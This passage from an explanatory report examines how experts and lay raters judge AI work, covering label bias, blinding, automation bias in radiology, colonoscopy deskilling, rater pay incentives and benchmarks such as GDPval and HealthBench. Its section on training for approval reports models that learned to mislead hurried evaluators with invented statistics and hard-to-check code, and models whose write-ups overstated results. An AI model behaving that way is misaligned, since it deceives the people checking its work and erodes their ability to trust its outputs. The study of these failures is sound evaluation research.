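| General readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |

The same writers mostly rejected the prompted AI's writing and then mostly preferred the fine-tuned AI's. Their careers were equally at stake in both comparisons, so that stake can't explain the change. If they had been determined to defend human writing whatever the machine produced, they would have rejected the fine-tuned AI's writing too.

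A skeptic can reply that the writers were biased against AI text throughout but couldn't recognize it in the fine-tuned passages. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, the writers were less likely to choose those that Pangram rated as more AI-like. They may have marked these passages down because they recognized them as AI-written, or they may have disliked the same features that Pangram detected.

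Some evidence supports the second explanation. Clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between Pangram's scores and the writers' choices before fine-tuning, and for almost none of it afterwards. The writers also agreed with each other much more than the general readers did, and they gave specific reasons. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) describes two writers who independently faulted the same imitation of Annie Ernaux for explaining too much.

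So a writer who complained about the prompted passages had probably noticed real flaws, at least by her profession's standards. General readers minded those flaws less, since they slightly preferred the AI's writing even before fine-tuning. The results don't show that AI can write a better novel, because the passages were short and the human writers were imitating other people instead of using their own voices.

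After the study, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers and showed them AI passages that the writers had preferred. One was "pretty horrified" and had thought she was better at recognizing AI writing. Another worried about having rewarded readability over originality. Some began to value writing more for the process and intention behind it than for the quality of the text.

The writers may have been right to reconsider, but a judge who changes her standard after learning who made the work can no longer give a blind verdict. Haverals and Martin found a similar shift in their label experiment, where judges praised or criticized the same feature depending on who they thought had written the text. The interviews therefore can't replace the writers' original choices as evidence of quality.

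### When raters can guess who made the work

Removing the label doesn't blind raters who recognize a machine's style. Researchers can measure how well blinding worked by asking raters, after they have scored everything, whether they think a person or a machine made each item.

In the leaflet example, the "machine" label cost 8 points. Suppose the company now removes the labels, but translators still guess "machine" for 80% of the machine leaflets and 20% of the human ones. If a guess lowers the score as much as a label does, the bias that remains is:

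8 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 4.8 points

Blinding has removed less than half of the label effect. If translators guessed "machine" equally often for both kinds of leaflet, the remaining bias would be zero, even if each translator felt sure of her guesses.

Xiong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Creativity and Evaluation Bias Toward Generative AI Artworks among University Students*, found that students were barely better than chance at identifying whether a person or AI had made a short poem (55% correct) and worse than chance for oil paintings (41%). They still gave lower creativity scores to the works they attributed to AI, whoever had made them.

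Such a result doesn't prove that suspicion lowered the scores. The students may have disliked a painting first and then decided that a machine made it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people were more likely to credit a work to a person if they liked it, whether they were asked first about liking or about who made it. For the same reason, raters who guess correctly aren't necessarily biased. If machine leaflets really are worse, a translator could identify many of them by guessing "machine" whenever she sees bad work.

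In another experiment, Xiong and colleagues assigned the labels at random, and works labeled as AI again got lower creativity scores. So believing that a machine made something lowers its score, even if dislike also leads people to suspect a machine. The effect was smaller among students who had more experience with AI.

If researchers ask about authorship before the scoring is over, they may create the suspicion they want to measure. The study of AI labels on faces cites an experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by people, in which an AI label reduced trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles.

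Wrong guesses can also hurt people who don't use AI. One digital artist in the survey of visual artists had seen colleagues falsely accused of using it. "I now record the creation process of most things," the artist wrote, to have proof.

### When people prefer the machine

People don't always mark automated work down. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared unlabeled human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI's.

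In *Creative destruction* (2026), games made entirely by AI did better in an experimental market than games by amateurs and professionals, even when the researchers made the games' origin obvious to players. The human producers had expected their own games to sell better and changed their minds only after seeing the AI at work. A practitioner can sincerely overrate her own work, so her judgment that a machine's work is worse may be wrong even if she feels no hostility towards the machine.

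Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm aversion*, found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often avoided it even when it forecast better than a person. A translator who corrects machine drafts all day may be especially prone to this, because she sees the machine's mistakes but not the ones she would have made herself.

In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite tendency among people who had not seen an algorithm fail just beforehand. Participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise their answer. They generally moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from people. National security professionals, who made forecasts as part of their work, gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did, which made their estimates less accurate. The radiologists who gave too little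 weight to an AI's reading of chest X-rays made a similar mistake.

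## Why evaluators miss flaws or let them pass

Experts who rate some machine work too low may still accept other machine work that is bad. That lowers their detection rate, and a company that relies on their approval will print a faulty leaflet. An evaluator may let a flaw pass because she lacks the knowledge to see it or the time to look for it. She may also find the text persuasive, trust the machine more than her own judgment, or earn more by approving.

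### Flaws that expertise doesn't reveal

Crowd workers missed translation errors that professionals caught, but even professionals cannot see some flaws. The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers then checked it against 38,455 hospital stays. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms.

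A doctor on the ward could not have worked out those figures, however much she knew about sepsis. She sees one patient at a time, and when the model misses a case, she gets no alert to complain about.

The same review describes a program that selected patients for extra care, using past spending on each patient as a measure of illness. Because less is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses, the program passed over many Black patients who needed help. In a simulation, replacing spending with a direct measure of illness raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. To spot the fault, a nurse would have needed to know what the programmers had designed the program to predict.

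### Three minutes to check an answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested evaluators who had relevant skills but little time. They hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. Each evaluator saw a passage, a question with two possible answers, and a language model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. The official answers came from people who had no time limit.

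In a similar task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, whereas the benchmark that supplied the problems had about 34.

Even with ordinary models, the evaluators misjudged 41% to 43% of the answers to reading questions, where guessing would have made them wrong half the time. They misjudged 31% of the programs.

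Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit, so their experiment can't show how much a longer limit would have helped. Research is mixed on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automated advice, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI.

### Training a model to win approval

Wen's team wanted to know how training on human approval would affect these error rates. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings. They then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters approve of convincing mistakes, this process rewards the model for making them.

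The researchers trained one model on ratings from people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit, and another on the preferences of visitors to a public chatbot-comparison site. They had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, as a stand-in for a hurried evaluator.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
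|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, ratings without a time limit | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading questions, chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models became hardly any more accurate. In the first row, the evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. They were trying at least as hard as before, since they used the full three minutes both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

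The trained models made up more convincing evidence. One backed a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The untrained model also made things up, but its inventions were sometimes irrelevant, and it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained models also wrote programs that were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one case, a trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test the evaluator wrote.

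When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead of approval, the models improved at the task and misled evaluators far less often. This is good evidence that rewarding approval caused the problem.

The percentages come from models that were small even for 2024, so they don't show how often people accept a leading model's mistakes in 2026. But developers would face the same problem wherever they reward answers that their raters can't check.

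A reader can also go wrong by trusting an AI's account of its own work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI asked leading models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, although the models' experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The models' write-ups overstated these results. Owen and Bye could compare the results with the human method's measured gain, but a manager who read only the write-up would have had no such check and might have approved the method. The experiment doesn't establish whether training on approval caused the models to exaggerate.

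### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output or advice when it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured it in 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI suggested a rating for each one. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

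| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Dratsch said in RSNA's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) that this surprised him.

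The drop of up to 60 points is the gap between radiologists' accuracy with correct advice and with wrong advice, so it doesn't isolate the harm from wrong advice. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how the same radiologists would have done alone. If an inexperienced radiologist would have rated half of the mammograms correctly without help, correct advice raised her score by 30 points and wrong advice lowered it by 30. The supposed AI was also wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers.

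*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations both with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. Lehman had suspected a similar effect among radiologists who used computer-aided detection.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in brain scans. Some scans showed harmless features that an AI had wrongly marked. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the marks. Experience seems to have protected readers better here than in Dratsch's experiment,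 though each group contributed only 30 readings under each condition.

Training people to evaluate AI output may not be enough to stop them from missing its flaws. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice as large. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because it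 had no comparison group of doctors who hadn't taken it.

Doctors also defer to human experts. In another experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the same wrong advice did about as much damage when doctors thought it came from a human expert. Advice can also make people more confident without making them look again. In the 2026 study *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, when radiology residents changed only their confidence in a reading after seeing an AI's output, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgment.

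But people often resist advice too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with US Army cadets at West Point. Participants made an identification, saw advice that was sometimes wrong, and could then change their answer. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. Giving their own answer first may have made them harder to sway. In a randomized trial, 50 American doctors also gained little from access to GPT-4, scoring 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

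Evaluators don't automatically approve a machine's output. A company can't assume that an evaluator has either followed the machine or ignored it, so it has to measure what she does when the machine is wrong.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

Automation bias affects judgments people make while they can see the machine's advice. People who get used to the advice may also become worse at working without it, which is a separate problem.

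In late 2021, four Polish centers introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. They used it only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its arrival and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

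Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards they found one in 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The researchers found no change in the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind.

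A journal comment quoted by Scimex called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, pointed out that the patients before and after may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The study also didn't record how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for adenomas.

Time pressure could matter a great deal here. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on 1 January 2022, and the centers used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully without having lost any skill.

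The results with AI add to this doubt. In the later period, doctors with the AI switched on found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. Lost skill could explain this if the doctors had become so much less careful in searching that the AI couldn't make up the difference. But the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, everyone may have been in a hurry, or the gap could be chance.

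By contrast, a larger Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), found no decline in detection without AI among 4,712 matched patients. It followed one center for three years after the center had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better at it even in the rooms without AI, and the others stayed about the same. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring but noted that some of the researchers had developed the AI system.

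Researchers also disagree about what to call the Polish result if it is real. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) preferred "skill reallocation". They suggested that doctors with AI might pay less attention to each frame of video and more to exposing the whole bowel wall, which would be harmless unless the AI fails or is absent. Replying to them and other critics, the Polish researchers said their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

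Researchers could test this better by giving AI to some centers now and others later, then comparing examinations done without AI in the same months. If detection fell only where doctors had used AI, neither the season nor a national change in screening could explain it. If the researchers then took the AI away, a quick recovery in detection would suggest that doctors had merely stopped paying attention, and a slow one that they had lost a skill.

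Until someone does this, the Polish study is a reason to test experts' unaided judgment regularly, but it doesn't prove that AI weakens that judgment. Experts may be the last to report any decline, since a doctor who misses an adenoma doesn't know it was there.

### Pay that discourages complaints

An evaluator who sees a flaw may still have a reason not to report it. Wen's evaluators had the opposite incentive, because they earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one. At three minutes a question, that is $30 to $60 an hour. They still accepted most of the trained models' wrong answers, so decent pay and a bonus for accuracy are not enough to make people notice flaws.

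Payment rules can also affect whether raters admit they don't know. For a verdict on a program given with complete confidence, Wen and colleagues paid $9 if it was correct and $1 if it was wrong. They paid $2 for "unsure". An evaluator with no idea whether a program worked would therefore earn $2 by saying so, but an average of $5 by guessing and claiming to be certain. The researchers had wanted to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warned that the confidence ratings were not true probabilities.

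Paying raters by quantity gives them even more reason to miss flaws or let them pass. Suppose a platform pays $1 per item whatever the verdict. (This and the examples that follow are invented.) A rater who glances at each item for two minutes earns $30 an hour, while one who checks properly for ten minutes earns $6. If every rejection also requires a written explanation that takes three minutes, each one costs the faster rater $1.50 in lost earnings, which is more than the item pays. A target of 20 items an hour puts similar pressure on raters paid by the hour, because they can finish only six if each check takes ten minutes.

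The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, and also when they had a favorable view of AI.

A platform may also dismiss raters who often disagree with the majority. This is reasonable, since careless raters disagree with others more than careful ones do, and it works for flaws that most raters can see. But suppose a medical translator finds serious errors in 15 of every 100 leaflets, her colleagues see none of them, and the platform dismisses anyone who disagrees with the majority on more than 10% of items. To keep her job, she has to approve at least five of those 15 leaflets, knowing they are faulty. The platform will then record high inter-rater agreement, which looks like a sign of quality.

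Raters who are short of time can also ask a chatbot to judge the work for them. If five raters ask the same chatbot, their five approvals may be worth no more than one. If that chatbot is also the model that produced the work, it may again miss errors it missed the first time.

Experts who rate output to train an AI system have conflicting incentives. A Somali translator might want the machine to stay bad, because a good one could replace her. But her ratings alone will hardly affect how good it becomes, and they may affect whether she gets more rating work. If the company keeps raters who are quick and cause no trouble, she gains by approving. So she may be too lenient when a company pays her to rate a machine, even if she would be too critical of one that competed with her for a translation job.

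### What silence from such raters is worth

If a hurried rater reports no flaws in a leaflet, that is weak evidence that the leaflet is good, because she would often have reported none in a bad one too. The lack of complaints is stronger evidence when it comes from a translator with a contract to protect, since she has a reason to point out flaws.

Wen's results suggest how weak evaluators' approval can be as evidence that an answer is right. Evaluators accepted 70.2% of the wrong answers from the model trained on chatbot users' preferences. Even if they had also accepted every right answer, their approval would have raised the chance that an answer was right from 50% to only 59%. Before the training, approval could have raised that chance to at most 68%, and neither figure is high enough to justify printing a dosage leaflet.

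A lack of objections is the weakest evidence of quality when raters approve everything to save time. A rule against disagreeing with the majority causes a different problem, because it keeps a specialist from reporting the errors that only she can see. Before a company counts her approval in the machine's favor, it should find out what she would have lost by objecting and slip in leaflets with known errors to see how many she lets through.

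## How to design an expert rating of AI output

Suppose the drug company now has a stock of machine-translated Somali leaflets and wants to know what share of their sections are fit to print. It could pay one translator $60 an hour to read 60 sections, at five minutes each, and count how many she accepts. That would cost $300, but the count would depend on her skill, her haste and her interest in the result as well as on the translations. A study that separates these would cost more than ten times as much. (All the prices and amounts in this example are invented.)

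### Choosing the raters and the standard

Since nearly every qualified rater has some stake, the company should recruit people whose stakes differ. It might hire a translator who would lose contracts if the machine did well, one who earns her living by correcting machine drafts, a retired translator, and a Somali-speaking pharmacist who earns nothing from translation. If the first translator rejects many more machine sections than the others do but about as many human ones, her stake is a likely reason. With only one person of each kind, the reason could also be her training or temperament, so a larger study would need several of each. The three extra readers cost another $900, and in a small language the company may struggle to find four qualified people. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of AI answers to Chinese medical questions, compared two groups of doctors on 82,500 verdicts, though the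 groups differed in seniority rather than stake.

Before anyone reads a translation, the company should write down what counts as unfit to print. For example, a section might fail if it would lead a patient to take the wrong dose, take it at the wrong time or miss a warning. This stops raters from changing the standard once they suspect who did the work, as some of the writers did after learning that they had preferred AI passages. It also stops the company from choosing whichever standard favors the machine. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests AI summaries of medical research, plans to have physicians grade 52 answers without knowing their source, and has fixed the sample and the analysis before any grades exist. Nobody can foresee every fault, so raters should be able to report ones the standard doesn't cover, and the company should count those separately.

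The company then hides who made each section by putting all the texts in the same font and layout and removing file names and other traces, which takes a few hours of clerical work. It shouldn't rewrite stiff phrases to disguise the machine's writing, because stiffness may be one of the faults it wants to measure. Some raters will therefore still guess which sections the machine wrote, and the company can ask for their guesses after the scoring, which takes little time.

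### Adding human work and planted errors

The company adds 40 human translations to the 60 machine-translated sections to measure how often the raters reject good work. Two other translators have checked these 40 line by line. The company also adds 20 sections with planted errors, ten in human translations and ten in machine translations, to measure how often the raters accept bad work. At $5 a reading, four raters cost $800 for the 40 checked sections and $400 for the 20 faulty ones.

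A planted error is useful only if it resembles the errors the machine makes. Raters would notice a nonsense word at once, but they might miss a smoothly written sentence that leaves out a warning. Whoever plants the errors therefore needs to study the machine's real mistakes first. Raters who know they are being tested may also read more carefully than usual, so the study may overstate how many errors they normally catch.

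Raters should mark where each error occurs and explain it, as in error annotation, so that a translator who dislikes machines can't fail a section just by giving it a low score. If writing up an error takes three minutes, the company should pay $3 for the write-up, or raters will save time by approving sections that contain errors.

Paying raters for accuracy gives them a reason to check carefully. The company might pay $10 for each error that an adjudicator confirms and deduct $2 for each objection the adjudicator rejects. With no deduction, a rater would earn the most by objecting to everything. With these amounts, she gains on average by raising any point with more than a one-in-six chance of being a real error. That low threshold suits a dosage leaflet, but for an advertising slogan the company would want a larger deduction. The bonus may be too small to sway someone with a $600 contract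 at stake, which is another reason to use raters with different stakes.

The adjudicator settles disputes by comparing the disputed line with the English. She shouldn't know who raised the objection or whether a person or a machine wrote the line. She removes errors that only one rater imagined, but any bias she has affects every disputed case. Forty disputes at ten minutes each would cost $400. Having a second adjudicator review a sample of them would show how much the rulings depend on her.

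Finally, the company publishes what each group of raters stood to gain, who paid for the study and what result the payer wanted. This lets readers compare the groups, though it doesn't make a biased verdict accurate. Disclosure can also expose raters to pressure from colleagues or clients, so the company should describe the raters' stakes without naming them.

### Correcting for imperfect raters

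Even careful raters reject some good sections and accept some bad ones. The company can correct for this if it knows how often they do each. Let p be the true share of good sections, s the share of good sections that raters accept, and b the share of bad ones that they accept. The share they accept overall, q, is then:

q = s × p + b × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives:

p = (q − b) / (s − b)

Suppose raters accept 34% of the machine's sections and 68% of the good human ones. If they accept no bad sections, then 0.34 / 0.68, or 50%, of the machine's sections are good. METR likewise divided AI patches' acceptance rates by 68%, which assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch.

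If raters accept 10% of the sections with planted errors, the estimate becomes 0.24 / 0.58, or 41%. Out of 100 machine sections, about 41 are then good, and raters accept 28 of those and 6 of the 59 bad ones, for a total of 34.

These estimates are less exact than they look. A baseline of 68% from 47 human items, as in METR's study, is compatible with a true rate between about 54% and 80%, so even if b is zero, the share of good machine work could be between about 43% and 63%. The result is even less certain when raters can hardly tell good work from bad, and no formula can correct for raters who can't see the flaws. If raters accept 70% of good sections and 60% of bad ones, an observed acceptance rate of 64% means that 40% of the sections are good, while 67% means that 70% are.

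### When raters are stricter with machines

The correction takes s and b from human work and applies them to machine work, so it assumes that raters are equally strict with both. A label effect breaks this assumption. For example, raters who recognize the machine's style might accept only 58% of its good sections instead of 68%. The table shows how this and the opposite problem change the result when the observed acceptance rate is 34%.

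| Raters' treatment of machine work | s | b | True share of good sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as human work | 0.68 | 0.10 | 41% |
| Good sections rejected more often | 0.58 | 0.10 | 50% |
| Bad sections accepted more often | 0.68 | 0.20 | 29% |

A company that used the human baseline would report 41% in all three cases. That figure would make the machine's output look worse than it is in the second case and better than it is in the third. The third case can occur if the machine's errors are more fluent than a person's.

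The ten planted errors in machine sections help to check b. To check s, the company needs machine sections that it knows are good. It could have two translators compare 20 machine sections with the English, without a time limit, and correct any errors. If raters accept the corrected sections less often than equally good human sections, the company should use the lower rate. The raters would cost another $400, besides the two translators' pay, and those translators may be too strict or too lenient with machine output.

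### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Sometimes nobody knows in advance which items are good. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene described a way to estimate each rater's error rates using only the pattern of agreement among the raters. They had in mind cases such as several anesthetists judging whether the same patients were fit for surgery.

The calculation starts with a rough guess about each item, usually the majority verdict. It treats those verdicts as true and works out how often each rater accepts good and bad items. It then uses these rates to recalculate the chance that each item is good, giving more weight to the more reliable raters. The rates are then updated using the new chances, and the process repeats until the numbers stop changing.

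Suppose that this process has produced the following rates for three translators, and that half of all sections are good:

| Translator | Accepts good sections | Accepts bad sections | Verdict on one section |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | Reject |
| B | 80% | 30% | Accept |
| C | 60% | 50% | Accept |

The odds that the section is good are:

0.1/0.9 × 0.8/0.3 × 0.6/0.5 = 0.36

That is a 26% chance, so the company should reject the section although most of the translators accepted it.

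The method needs at least three raters, or some other information, because when two raters disagree, their ratings alone don't show which one is wrong. It also depends on assuming that raters are right more often than not. Otherwise, the same data could mean that every "good" section was bad and every rater was usually wrong.

A more troublesome assumption is that raters make their mistakes independently. If they all mark down a machine's style, their agreement looks like accuracy. The calculation can also underrate the best rater. If only a medical specialist can see certain errors, the majority will pass the faulty leaflets, so the first round scores her as rejecting good work and later rounds give her objections little weight. The company can prevent this by planting errors, because it knows that she is right about those.

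Dawid and Skene's basic model also assumes that each rater has the same error rates on easy and hard items. Medical ratings suggest that this assumption can be badly wrong. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether AI answers met particular criteria. Differences in how lenient the physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the choice of criterion explained 15.8%. The other 81.8% depended on the case or on how a particular physician reacted to it. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians reduced the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Adjusting for strict and lenient raters would therefore have achieved little here.

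### Paying for honesty without an answer key

If the company has no planted errors and no adjudicator, it also needs another way to reward accuracy. It could pay a rater when her verdict matches a colleague's, but that can reward her for hiding a flaw.

Suppose that 10% of sections are bad, and that each translator sees a flaw in 80% of the bad ones and imagines a flaw in 10% of the good ones. When one translator sees a flaw, the chance that the section is bad is 47%. The chance that her colleague will also report a flaw is 43%, so she is more likely to match her colleague by saying the section is fine.

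In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a better rule, called peer prediction. The company treats a rater's report as a forecast of what her colleague will report. If she reports a flaw, the company enters a 43% forecast that her colleague will report one too. If she reports no flaw, it enters 12%. The company then pays her according to the forecast's accuracy. For example, it could pay $10 minus $10 times the square of the forecast's error, counting a colleague's report of a flaw as 1 and no flaw as 0. A rater who has seen a flaw can then expect $7.55 if she reports it and $6.57 if she hides it, so she can expect to earn more by being honest, as long as her colleague is honest too.

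To set these forecasts, the company has to know how common bad sections are and how well translators detect them, which may be what it was trying to find out. The rule is also open to collusion. If all the translators agree never to report a flaw, each earns $9.86 a section, compared with an average of $8.73 if they are all honest. They don't need to meet to do this, since each may guess that the others will report no flaws because that is easier.

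In 2004, Drazen Prelec, a psychologist and economist, published a scoring rule called the Bayesian truth serum, which doesn't require the company to know the rates in advance. Each rater gives her own verdict and predicts how the others will answer. She scores points if her verdict turns out to be more common than the raters predicted, and also for predicting accurately. Suppose 30 of 100 translators call a leaflet faulty, when the typical prediction was that 20 would. The score for "faulty" is the logarithm of 0.30/0.20, or 0.41, and the score for "fine" is the logarithm of 0.70/0.80, or −0.13, so "faulty" scores higher even though it is the minority view.

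The rule works because someone who holds an opinion has reason to think it is more common than other people suppose. A translator who sees a flaw can treat her own judgment as evidence that others will see it too. If raters start from the same beliefs and update them by Bayes' rule, each does best by answering honestly when the others do, so she has no reason to side with the majority.

Prelec's original result was for very large groups, and the drug company has four translators. Raters may also find the scoring too obscure to see why honesty pays, and they can still agree beforehand on what to say. Most importantly, both rules reward sincere answers even when they are wrong. Translators who dislike a harmless phrase because it sounds machine-written earn just as much for saying so as they would if it were a real error. Under peer prediction, a specialist may lose money by reporting a problem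 her colleagues can't see. These rules are best used for matters of opinion or to supplement planted errors.

### GDPval: professionals compare work from their own field

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is among the largest attempts to have experts judge AI work across many jobs. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as writing a manual or a financial analysis. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared unlabeled human and AI work, said which they preferred and explained why.

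The graders came from occupations that AI might partly replace, so they had a general reason to prefer the human work, though any single verdict was unlikely to affect their own jobs. OpenAI, which ran the project, had a more direct interest because the test compared its models with its competitors'. The best model in the first results was a competitor's, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which is some evidence that OpenAI hadn't biased the test in its own favor. Experts rated Claude's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

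OpenAI hid authorship only in part, removing model names from files but leaving style and content unchanged. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, that Claude often wrote in the first person and that Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs also contained black squares in place of some characters. A grader who had seen a few of these PDFs could probably recognize another, but the squares were also a fault that any client would mind.

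In GDPval, two experts who judged the same work agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half agreement. Picking winners at random would have produced 50% agreement. One grader's preference is therefore weak evidence about one piece of work, so GDPval collected nine comparisons for each model on each task, or 1,980 per model. Each comparison took over an hour, so grading one model took roughly a working year of expert time.

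OpenAI also trained an automated grader to save this expense. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, but it was based on GPT-5 and agreed with them less on output from OpenAI's most capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models tend to favor their own answers.

Scores have risen quickly. A 2026 conference poster, *GDPval*, put the top model at about 74% wins or ties against professionals. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, so the complaint that AI can't produce professional documents of this kind is out of date. The measure slightly favors the models because it counts every tie for them. If experts called 10% of comparisons a tie and split the rest evenly, a model no better than the professionals would score 55%.

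By July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) was reporting results from a related test, GDPval-AA, as Elo scores, which are calculated from head-to-head comparisons, like chess ratings. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 1,748 and Claude Fable 5 about 1,760. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, a later version of the test, lists Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866, ahead of Muse Wonder Full with 1,857. On the usual Elo scale, a nine-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons. These scores rank models against each other, but they don't show how often a professional would prefer a model's work to a colleague's.

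GDPval also can't show whether the preferred document was good enough to use. Two tax memos may both contain a mistake that would cost the client money, and the grader still has to choose one or call a tie. She spends about an hour grading work that takes an expert seven hours on average to produce, so she may well miss a hidden mistake in either memo. Asking her whether she would send the work to a client would address the first problem, and planting errors in some of it would address the second. The tasks also came with full instructions, and models did worse when OpenAI left out some of the context.

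### HealthBench: physicians write the criteria

In HealthBench, another OpenAI test, physicians write the criteria for a good answer, and a model checks whether each answer meets them. According to *EvidenceAgentBench*, the test covers 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, each of which adds or subtracts points. For a question about chest pain, a reply might earn ten points for telling the user to call an ambulance and lose eight for recommending the wrong drug.

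This separates the experts' knowledge from their feelings about a particular answer. A physician who dislikes AI can set a high standard, but she can't apply it more strictly to a new model than to a human colleague. The physicians' stake therefore matters less than in GDPval. OpenAI's stake matters more, since it designed the test, works with the physicians and supplied the grader, GPT-4.1. Removing names from the answers doesn't help much if a model gives higher scores to text like its own.

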